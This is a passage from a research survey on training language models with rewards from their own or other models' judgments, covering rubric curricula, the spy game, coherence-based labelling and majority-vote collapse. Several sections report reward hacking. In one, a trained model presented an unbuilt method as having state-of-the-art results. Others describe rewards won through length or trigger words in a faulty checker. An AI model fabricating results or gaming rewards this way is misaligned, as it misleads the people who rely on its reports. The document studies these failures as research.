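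Even the choice of questions can reveal their answers. A question such as "Will the minister resign before June?" can resolve to yes in March but cannot resolve to no until June. A developer who collects resolved questions of this kind in April will find only those that resolved to yes. Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also showed the model each training question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise outcomes.

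When a model forecasts events that have not happened yet, the outcomes cannot have leaked to it. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which a model forecasts open questions and trains on them after they resolve. Its forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. But the model has to wait for the outcomes, so this method suits events that resolve within days better than research bets that take years.

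### Training judgment of research ideas

Published research offers similar material, since later papers show how earlier ideas fared. Some teams train models on experimental results and others on citations.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from conference papers and labelled which idea in each pair did better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. After training on 6,000 pairs, and with access to earlier papers, GPT-4.1 improved from 51.4% to 77.0% accuracy on new pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts.

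Researchers seldom write papers about ideas that failed, so published results are a selected sample. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that the skill extends beyond published work.

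Training on the model's own reasoning did not work as well as training on the results. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain its predictions, kept only the explanations that led to correct predictions, and trained it on those. Its accuracy was then 48.0%, slightly below the untrained model's. A model that is right half the time will often reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a filter that checks only the answer keeps those bad reasons in the training data.

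Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found the same weakness in models that they rewarded for correct predictions. One stopped writing reasoning partway through training but still reached 72.7% accuracy. Another often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent" when neither description had a date. Much of what their most accurate model learned did not transfer to other fields. The model, which has eight billion parameters, scored 77.1% on language-processing benchmarks but only 45.7% on benchmarks from other fields. Random answers would score 25%, because an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders of presentation.

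A benchmark result shows that a method worked on a particular test. Citations measure how much other researchers took up a paper, which depends partly on its field, visibility and current fashion. An important paper may attract few citations for years. Researchers cite a finished paper with its results, while a judge of proposals sees only the idea.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced some of these problems by comparing papers from the same field and period. Training on such pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy at picking the more cited paper from 69.7% to 82.7%. The improvement was almost as large on papers published after the training period. Accuracy also rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched by author and institution, or by topic, so the judge had learned more than to favour famous names and popular subjects.

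Their next experiment used a smaller citation-trained judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the team used the same judge without its citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the apparent improvement required no information about citations. Since nobody carried out the ideas, the experiment cannot show whether they were better or only more appealing to language models.

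*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) provides a clear example of that risk. The paper trained a model by rewarding ideas that a citation-trained judge predicted would have high impact. The share of ideas that a panel of three GPT models rated as impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%, but the individual raters accepted anywhere from 19.9% to 81.8% of the trained model's ideas. One of its proposals, for detecting faked faces, reported state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks even though nobody had built the method. The model had apparently learned to describe an idea as if it had already succeeded.

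### Three substitutes for waiting

A developer who cannot wait for outcomes has three alternatives:

| Substitute | Is it outside evidence? | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved past questions | Yes, provided that no answers leak | Current conditions, and the results of options that nobody tried |
| Short-term proxies, such as early citations, benchmark scores or market prices | Yes, but about the proxy | Whatever separates the proxy from the final result |
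| The model's own verdict | No | All contact with the result |

Questions with known outcomes are the best choice where enough of them exist, because the outcomes can show that the model was wrong. They help only if the future resembles the past and the task offers cues that predict the outcome, which long-range political forecasting seems to lack. Such questions are scarce for strategy, because the plans that organisations rejected are seldom recorded.

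Proxies arrive sooner and may be less noisy than a single outcome. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. A market price of 70% is more informative than a single yes-or-no outcome, but a model trained on prices also learns the crowd's mistakes. A judge trained on a proxy learns from outside evidence about existing papers, but its verdict on a newly generated idea is still an unchecked prediction.

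The model's own verdict costs almost nothing and is available for any plan, but it cannot reveal that a promising approach will fail.

For a long plan, a developer can ask the model to forecast early milestones, such as whether a medical trial will recruit 200 patients by June. Each milestone provides outside evidence within months and helps locate a failure. Milestones don't show whether the plan was the best one available, since a trial can recruit on schedule and still test the wrong drug.

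## Turning the model's verdicts into a training signal

Once a model has shown that it can recognise its better drafts, a developer must decide how to turn its verdicts into rewards. The judge can score each draft separately or compare drafts in pairs. The developer can freeze the judge or keep training it, and can keep the criteria fixed or change them during the run. People or the model can write the criteria. Several teams tested these choices in 2026, and two of them asked people to grade the results.

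### What happens with a fixed list of criteria

The simplest method is to give the judge a rubric and use its score for each draft as the reward. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction this way as a baseline. The reward climbed steadily to near its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as grader, levelled off early at between 55% and 65%.

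Another of their experiments suggests why. In separate 200-step runs, they trained the model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality rose until about step 100 and then declined. By then the model had probably learned what it could about good stories from that criterion, and further training raised that one score but made the stories worse in other ways.

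### A new criterion every 100 steps

Motwani and colleagues propose rubric curriculum training, which adds a new criterion at about the point where that decline would begin. They wrote 13 criteria for fiction. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the initial model compares all 28 pairs on one criterion at a time. For the first 100 steps, the only criterion is whether the story follows the prompt. Training then adds plot coherence at step 100, character at step 200, and so on up to originality at step 1,200.

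The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With $k$ criteria in use, for $k$ greater than 1, the reward of a story $y$ is:

$$R(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,W_k(y) + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} W_m(y)$$

Here $W_m(y)$ is the story's win rate on criterion $m$, meaning the share of comparisons it wins. The four condolence letters from earlier show the effect. Suppose the criteria are, in order, whether the letter fits the request, is warm, and is about this particular father. Draft B, the page of general remarks, wins on the first two, and draft A, which mentions the garden, wins on the third.

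| Draft | Fits the request | Warm | About this father | Reward with two criteria | Reward with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Training favours letters like B until the third criterion is added, and letters like A after that. The earlier criteria still count for half, so a letter that is personal but cold would not win.

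Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to judge one criterion at a time. An overall verdict mixes all the criteria, so it provides little information about any one of them. If a criterion has weight $\alpha$ in the overall verdict, and the two drafts are close enough that either could win, an overall verdict carries about $\alpha^2$ times as much information about that criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone. With 13 equally weighted criteria, that is 1/169 as much. Judging each criterion separately requires more comparisons, reaching 13 × 28 = 364 per prompt by the end of training, but a four-billion-parameter judge makes them with little compute, and a run took one to three days.

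After 1,300 steps, three professional annotators compared the trained model's stories with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and they showed no significant preference for longer stories. Their preference for the trained model was weakest on coherence, at 61.5%.

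The method also worked on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria for each. Training added a new criterion every 50 steps. The model's score rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed-rubric baseline. On the subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed, it rose by 25.4%, compared with 7.5%. However, the team built its 13 training criteria partly from the benchmark's grading rubrics, so the training target resembled the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the medical knowledge in those criteria rather than the model's own judgment.

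### Scores or comparisons

The fiction method replaced scores with comparisons and introduced the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues also tried each change alone. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the untrained model on two sets of writing prompts, as graded by GPT-5.2.

| Training signal | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, all criteria from the start | 57.5% | 61.1% |
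| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Comparisons did better than scores in every pairing, by 7 to 18 percentage points. Comparing drafts only requires getting their order right, while scoring them requires applying the same standard to each. Comparisons also still separate drafts when all of them are good and many would get nearly the same score.

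Adding the criteria gradually made much less difference to the win rate, which is surprising given the factor of 1/169. Perhaps the criteria overlap so much that a verdict on one also gives information about the others. The largest difference, 4.3 points, is also within the noise. A FictionBench evaluation covers only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, and when the team shuffled the order of the criteria, the win rate on Creative Writing V3 varied from 51.4% to 72.1%. There is better evidence that the gradual schedule keeps the model's writing varied. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, ended at 93% of its initial value with the gradual schedule, against 73% with the fixed rubric.

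On HealthBench the pattern was reversed. Scoring with a gradual schedule produced a gain of 13.4%, almost as much as the 14.6% from comparisons. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can read an answer on its own and check whether it meets a criterion such as listing a treatment's side effects. A developer might therefore score a research plan on whether it stays within budget and use comparisons to judge whether its central idea is promising.

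### Letting the model write the criteria

People can write 13 general criteria for all stories, but not a separate list for each of thousands of prompts. A model can write those lists, but Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts got worse when it used rubrics it had written without seeing any responses. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gave the model something to base its criteria on.

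Their method uses three copies of one model: a Challenger, a Judge and a Solver. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it, such as a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. The Judge, which is frozen, reads the same article and writes a rubric for the task. The Solver is given only the task and has to search for what it needs before answering. The Judge then marks each criterion in the rubric as met or not met. If the article is about a bridge, the task might be to explain why the bridge closed, and one criterion might be that the answer gives the year it closed.

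The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's answers meet half the criteria on average, because the Solver learns nothing from tasks it always passes or always fails. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the Challenger after the first of three rounds, the tasks became too easy for the Solver, which gained 0.8 points over the next two rounds instead of 3.4. The full method also reduces the reward for very long answers. Without that penalty, the model ended up worse than it started.

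Kwan and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on eight open-ended benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini as grader. The average scores rose by 5.4 to 10.4 points. On creative writing the gains were smaller but appeared in all three models:

| Model | Creative writing before | Creative writing after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.9 | 28.4 |
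| OLMo-3-7B | 14.8 | 18.7 |

When Kwan and colleagues left writing tasks out of the training, Qwen3-8B's creative writing score fell to 20.3, below that of the untrained model. This result is evidence against their suggestion that skills from research tasks carry over to creative writing. The gains in creative writing seem to depend on practising writing.

To find out which part of the Judge's work limits the results, they separately varied the size of the model that wrote the rubrics and the size of the model that graded with them, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the grader's size moved the average benchmark score by only 0.7 points. Compared with an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer, a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the score by 2.8 points, and a 32-billion-parameter one raised it by only 0.5. The smallest model's rubrics often left out facts from the article, so any answer on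 the topic met their criteria.

This result covers a single round of training on one model, and it probably depends on the kind of criterion. Almost any model can check whether an answer gives the right year, but applying a criterion such as "consoles without giving advice" takes judgment, so grading might well be the bottleneck for condolence letters. The method also relies on human-written articles to give the Judge information that the Solver has to find, and no such article exists for a condolence letter.

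### Hiding information to create a right answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, looked for a task with a right answer that a model can find only by noticing differences in quality. Their method, SpyRL, is based on a party game. One model plays all five players, and each player writes a story to a prompt. Four of them see the whole prompt, while the spy sees it with 20% of the text hidden. All five then read the stories and vote on who the spy is. The program that runs the game has a record of which player is the spy, so it can reward correct votes exactly.

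The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If the spy receives $m_s$ votes, one of the four other writers receives $m_j$, and those four average $\bar{m}$, the rewards are:

$$r_s = -\beta\,(m_s - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s - \bar{m}) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar{m})$$

The constant $\beta$ weights the contest between the spy and the others, and $\lambda$ weights the contest among the others. If both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one other writer gets two, then $\bar{m}$ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The writer with two votes gets −0.875, and each of the remaining three gets 1.125. The rewards always sum to zero. Because the spy has the harder job, the method subtracts the average reward for each role before training.

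Only the voters' rewards are fully verifiable, although Wang and colleagues describe these rewards in general that way. There is a right answer to who saw the damaged prompt, but not to which of the other four stories is best, so the votes that separate those four are ordinary model opinions. The voters' instructions are to look for shallow meaning, weak craft and low creativity. In a check on 100 games for each kind of task, GPT-4o gave lower rankings to players who received more votes. The check included the spies, so part of that link may only reflect that writers with a damaged prompt write worse stories and get caught.

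The results are nevertheless strong. After 100 training iterations, GPT-4o preferred the trained models' creative writing to the untrained models' as follows, and Gemini-3.5-Flash gave similar figures:

| Model | WritingPrompts | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.5% | 78.1% |

Ten doctoral students also ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They placed the trained Qwen3-4B above the untrained one 80.0% of the time on WritingPrompts and 85.0% on WritingBench. Each student assessed a different 40 prompts, so these figures can't show how much readers agree. GPT-4o rated the trained model's stories about equal to those of a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, which cost about $900.

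### Preferring the answer written with a hint

A developer can also build preference pairs without asking a model for verdicts. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the Proposer, to write questions with hints, and another, the Generator, to answer them. The Generator answers each question both with and without the hint. Direct preference optimization then treats the answer written with the hint as the better one, so that the Generator learns to write such answers without hints.

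The Proposer's reward depends on how much a hint changes the Generator's view of its own unaided answer $a$, which has $T$ tokens:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid \text{question}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid \text{question and hint})\Big]$$

Each term also conditions on the tokens before $a_t$. If $\delta$ is 0.3, the hint has made each token of the unaided answer about 26% less probable on average. Huang and colleagues reason that $\delta$ is large only if the question is hard and the hint contains something the Generator lacked. They subtract penalties for long hints and repeated questions. To train the Generator, they keep only the half of the pairs with lower $\delta$, because answers very unlike the model's usual ones can make training unstable.

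However, $\delta$ measures how much an answer changes, and a bad hint can change it as much as a good one. For a condolence letter, the hints "mention his garden" and "fill the page with advice" would both make the original draft less probable, and the method would prefer the new draft either way. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method comes close to the best possible policy, but the shortfall grows with the number of pairs in which the hint made the answer worse, which the method does not measure.

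The reported gains on Qwen and Llama models include 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, and 5.21 points on a mathematics contest. These results suggest that the hints help more often than they harm, at least on those tests.

### Freezing the judge or training it

Motwani et al. and Kwan et al. both froze the judge. A frozen judge can't drift, so it judges the same draft the same way at step 1,000 as at step 1. But it also can't improve, and as the drafts get better, it may no longer be able to tell which ones are best.

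Wang and colleagues compared the options directly, though only on mathematics. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 68.2% on a set of 500 problems. Training with frozen voters raised its score to 72.3%. When they updated writers and voters at the same time, the score fell to 53.1%, probably because unskilled voters gave the writers misleading rewards and the voters learned little from the worsening answers. The score reached 79.5% when they trained one at a time, switching when the voters became very accurate or started to fail.

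Training a judge is worthwhile, then, if the developer has something to train it on. The spy game supplies right answers, and human preferences can too. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of stories on more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, along with pairs on which several strong models agreed. The judge matched the screenwriters on only 68% of new pairs, even after direct training on expert choices, which suggests how hard the task is.

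Other methods train the judge on the model's assessments of its own judgments. Yuan and colleagues' original procedure added no new examples of judging after the first stage. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addressed this by giving the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares its judgments of an answer. The better and worse judgments form a preference pair, so the model practises judging as well as writing. The method also controls length, because answers otherwise grew rapidly. It improved the judge's agreement with people and with GPT-4 when applied to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *J-Zero* (2026) also aims to improve the judge, which evolves together with the models that set and solve the tasks.

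A meta-judge can catch a judgment that contradicts itself or ignores part of the letter. But if the model treats long letters as kinder, the meta-judge will approve judgments that reward length.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization, an approach from Anthropic, looks at many verdicts together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled examples, such as pairs of answers, and search for the set of labels that best hangs together according to the model. They score a set of labels $D$ as:

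$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label $y_i$ for its example $x_i$ after seeing all the other examples with their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the search could give every example the same label, which would be perfectly predictable but useless.

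The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway so that it can recover from an unlucky start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

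On tests of truthfulness and of mathematical solutions, models trained on these labels were about as accurate as models trained on the correct ones. On pairs of chatbot answers, they agreed with the majority choice of four people more often than models trained on crowdworkers' labels did. One likely reason is that only one crowdworker labelled each training pair, so those labels contained random error. Searching for coherent labels removes random error, much as Goldberg's formulas did for the clinicians.

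Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs for training a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. The resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model graded both assistants.

To find a limit of the method, they built a task it could not solve. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun, labelled a poem as better whenever it contained the word "sun", and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. The labels that the search found were no more accurate than guessing. "The poem that mentions the sun is better" is a coherent rule, but it doesn't match the model's concept of a good poem, so nothing led the search to it.

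*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the same limit theoretically, proving that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the model's expectations before training already closely approximate the process that generates the real data. For the letters, the search would do well if the model's idea of a good letter is close to that of bereaved readers. But if the model associates kindness with length, always labeling the longer letter as better is also coherent, and a developer who looked only at the coherence score could not tell the two cases apart.

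### Which gains people have confirmed

The table compares the methods from 2025 and 2026. All of them rely on some outside information, since even the hint method starts with a model trained on human text. They differ in what other outside information they use.

| Method | Model size | Added from outside | Length of training | Who graded the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric curriculum (Motwani and colleagues) | Mainly 4 billion; 0.6 to 14 billion in tests of scale | 13 criteria written by the researchers | 1,300 steps for fiction, 650 for health | Three professional annotators for fiction (4 billion only); models for the rest |
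| SCOPE (Kwan and colleagues) | 7 to 8 billion | Wikipedia articles | 60 steps for each trained role | GPT-5.4-mini |
| SpyRL (Wang and colleagues) | 4 and 8 billion | Prompts and documents, partly hidden from the spy | 100 iterations | Ten doctoral students for creative writing (4 billion only); GPT-4o and Gemini-3.5-Flash |
| G-Zero (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen and Llama models | Nothing further | Several rounds | Automatic benchmarks |
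| Internal Coherence Maximization (Wen and colleagues) | 8 and 70 billion; Claude 4 Sonnet | Unlabelled examples and a rule against contradictions | One search for labels, then training | Correct answers or four people's majority; a reward model for the assistant |

Two gains in open-ended writing are therefore based on human judgments, both of fiction by the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. People preferred the trained model's stories in 70.5% of pairs after rubric curriculum training and in 80% to 85% after the spy game. The prompts and readers differed, so these figures don't show that the spy game works better. Wen and colleagues' results on chatbot answers are also based on people's choices, but they measure a judge's accuracy, not the quality of a model's writing.

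Other models did the grading for the health advice, the larger models, all of the SCOPE results, and the test of scores against comparisons. Motwani and colleagues' annotators read stories from the full method and from the untrained model, so their verdicts show that the full method helped, but not which part of it did.

How much this matters depends on how closely model graders' verdicts match people's. On Creative Writing V3, the trained model's win rate was 69.3% when graded by GPT-5.2 but 59.2% when graded by Claude 4.5 Opus, whose average score for the trained model's stories was also slightly lower than for the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against their student readers. People agreed with 91.0% of its verdicts in favour of SpyRL, and it chose SpyRL's story in 93.8% of the cases where people did. But people preferred SpyRL's stories about four times in five,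 so a grader that always chose SpyRL would also have scored well. The figures imply that when readers preferred the other story, GPT-4o's verdict matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

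## What repeated rounds do to right and wrong beliefs

A gain after one round of training on a model's own verdicts does not guarantee a gain after ten, because each round starts from a model the earlier rounds have changed. Researchers have studied long runs mainly on mathematics problems, where they can compare the model's verdicts with the true answers. They disagree about the effect of training on wrong verdicts. Some argue that training makes whatever answer the model already favours more probable, right or wrong. Others argue that wrong verdicts on different problems largely cancel out, so a model can improve even on problems it used to get wrong.

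### How a vote becomes a certainty

A common self-generated reward for mathematics is the majority vote. The model answers a problem several times, and the training program treats the most common final answer as correct, even if fewer than half of the outputs give it. Outputs with this answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what this reward does to a single problem. Under the sharpening formula given earlier, the multiplier is $e^{1/\beta}$ for outputs that give the majority answer and 1 for the rest. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is:

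$$p' = \frac{p \cdot e^{1/\beta}}{p \cdot e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose a model answers 7 to a problem in 40% of its outputs, 9 in 35%, and something else in 25%. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is about 2.72, so the share of 7 after one round is 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.60), or 0.64. Each later round starts from the previous round's result.

| Round | Answers 7 | Answers 9 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
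| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If 7 is right, accuracy more than doubles. If 9 is right, accuracy falls from 35% to 4%, even though the model initially answered 9 almost as often as 7. The shares of 7 are upper limits, because a real update moves the model only part of the way to the formula's target.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same in every round and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its target. Without the second condition, the share could rise by smaller and smaller steps and level off at, for example, 60%. With both conditions, the remaining gap to 100% eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. If every update reached its target, each round would eventually reduce the gap to $e^{-1/\beta}$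 times its previous size, or about 37% when $\beta = 1$.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 answers per vote. Each majority answer started with a share of 7% to 15%, passed 98% within 50 steps, and never lost its lead. Ordinary runs use far fewer answers per vote, often eight, so when two answers are nearly tied, as with 7 and 9, either could win the early rounds.

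### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 competition problems. They compared rewards from majority votes with rewards from the true answers. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as true-answer rewards, and sometimes better, on three sets of test problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

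Adjusting the training settings mostly changed when the collapse came, not whether it did. With the most stable combination, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. A penalty for moving away from the reference model, with $\beta = 0.005$, delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. The standard runs had no such penalty, so the calculation with $\beta = 1$ shows the direction of the change but not its speed.

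The theorem alone does not explain the collapse. If every problem kept its first majority answer, accuracy would rise to the share of problems on which that answer was right and stay there. Some models collapsed before they had trained on any problem twice. Qwen2.5-1.5B was receiving almost no correct rewards by step 200. At 64 problems per step, it had trained on at most 12,800 of the 17,000 problems by then. Training on some problems must have damaged the model's answers to others.

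Runs on single problems came closer to the theorem. He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for outputs to which it gave a high average probability per token. Before and after training, they checked its greedy answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most probable next token. Two of the 25 answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident in the answer it started with. On the two problems where the greedy answer became right, the model's most confident sampled output was usually right from early on, even while the greedy answer was wrong.

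Yet training on wrong answers to one problem could improve answers to another. The team took six problems on which the model's most confident output was usually wrong, again trained the model on each alone, and then tested it on two other problems. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. Both problems had also improved in the earlier single-problem runs, so the model could already produce the right answers. It may have needed only to learn to favour its most confident outputs in general.

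The size of the training set mattered more than most other settings. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, and the model collapsed on sets of 512 or more but not on sets of 128 or fewer. They then trained it on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. The model settled on those wrong answers, but its scores on two separate competitions still rose. They argue that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512.

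This makes majority voting fairly safe for a developer who wants better answers to one small set of problems. When the team trained on the 40 problems of a single competition, accuracy rose and stayed higher on both those problems and the problems from another competition.

### Collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues also use the collapse to compare models. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the true ones. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. The measure predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate with 256 attempts and with one. With settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Training all seven on true answers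 used 5.6 times as many tokens as this test.

He and colleagues list not needing true answers as an advantage of the measure, but their definition compares each reward with the true one. A developer therefore needs an answer key for the problems in the test run, so the measure can't be used for tasks that have none, such as writing condolence letters. The correlation is also based on only seven models, which makes it better suited to choosing between candidates than to predicting how long a particular run will last.

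### Why one wrong label changes little

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, show that training on majority votes sometimes corrects a wrong majority on a problem outside the training set, so it must do more than make each training problem's most common answer more probable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance. Only three of the 68 right majorities became wrong.

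Their explanation begins with the batch, the set of problems that contribute to one update. For each problem, the program calculates a gradient, the change in the weights that would most increase the reward on that problem. It then applies the sum of these gradients to the weights, which all the problems share. In tests on a small Qwen model, the model's answer to a problem changed more than half as much after a step along another problem's gradient as after a step along the problem's own. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answer.

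A wrong label (a wrong answer that the program treats as correct) therefore has little effect on its own problem. In the first batch of the main run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of them.

A wrong label can also leave most of the rewards correct. Suppose three of 16 answers agree on a wrong number, one is right, and the other 12 are wrong in different ways. The vote rewards the three matching answers and gives nothing to the right one, but it also correctly gives nothing to the other 12. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

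### Shrinkage and misdirection

To measure how much harm the remaining errors do, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes, $G_{\text{vote}}$, with the update that true answers would produce from the same outputs, $G_{\text{true}}$. They split it into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\,G_{\text{true}} + E$$

Shrinkage, $s$, is the fraction of the true update that is missing from the vote-based update. It acts much like a lower learning rate, so it slows training without changing what the model learns. Misdirection, $E$, is the part of the vote-based update at right angles to the true one. Its relative size, $R$, is the length of $E$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{true}}$. At step 20 of the main run, $s$ was 0.02 and $R$ was 0.24, so the vote-based update retained 98% of the true update and its direction was off by 14 degrees.

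Misdirection depends on whether the errors on different problems point the same way. A hundred pushes of equal strength in unrelated directions add up to the strength of about ten, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred. If the error on a mislabelled problem is about as large as a typical true gradient, the formula from Wilson and colleagues becomes:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\,\rho_g}$$

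Here $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the share with wrong labels. The average alignment between the errors on two problems is $\rho_e$, and the average alignment between their true gradients is $\rho_g$. Alignment is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$, with $\rho_e = 0$ for random errors and $\rho_e = 0.04$ for shared ones.

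| Problems per update | Misdirection from random errors | Misdirection from shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Larger batches reduce the effect of random errors because the true gradients share a direction and accumulate faster. They cannot remove shared errors, which accumulate as fast as the true gradients. In the mathematics runs, majority-vote errors behaved like random ones. At the start of training, their alignment was about 30 to 60 times lower than that of the true gradients.

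Wilson and colleagues then compared random errors with shared ones. They flipped some of the true rewards for one set of outputs, from right to wrong or wrong to right. In one version they chose the flips at random, and in the other they rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how well the resulting update agreed with the update from the true rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means a direction away from the true update. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

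| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would thus train the model very differently. Random flips shrink the expected update to 60% of its size without changing its direction, and this matches the judge's signal strength $J$ of 0.6. The length rule turns the update by about 73 degrees.

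Some shared errors are less harmful. In the same comparison, an off-the-shelf reward model's errors were slightly more aligned across problems than those from the length rule, yet the agreement between its update and the true one was 0.98. For a reward for length alone, the agreement was −0.42. A developer therefore needs to know the size and direction of a shared error, as well as whether it exists.

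### Whole runs with planted errors

The flipping experiment compared single updates. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker for decimal arithmetic, then used it to train models for up to 500 steps. The table gives the models' accuracy on new problems.

| What the checker did | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
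| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepted any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

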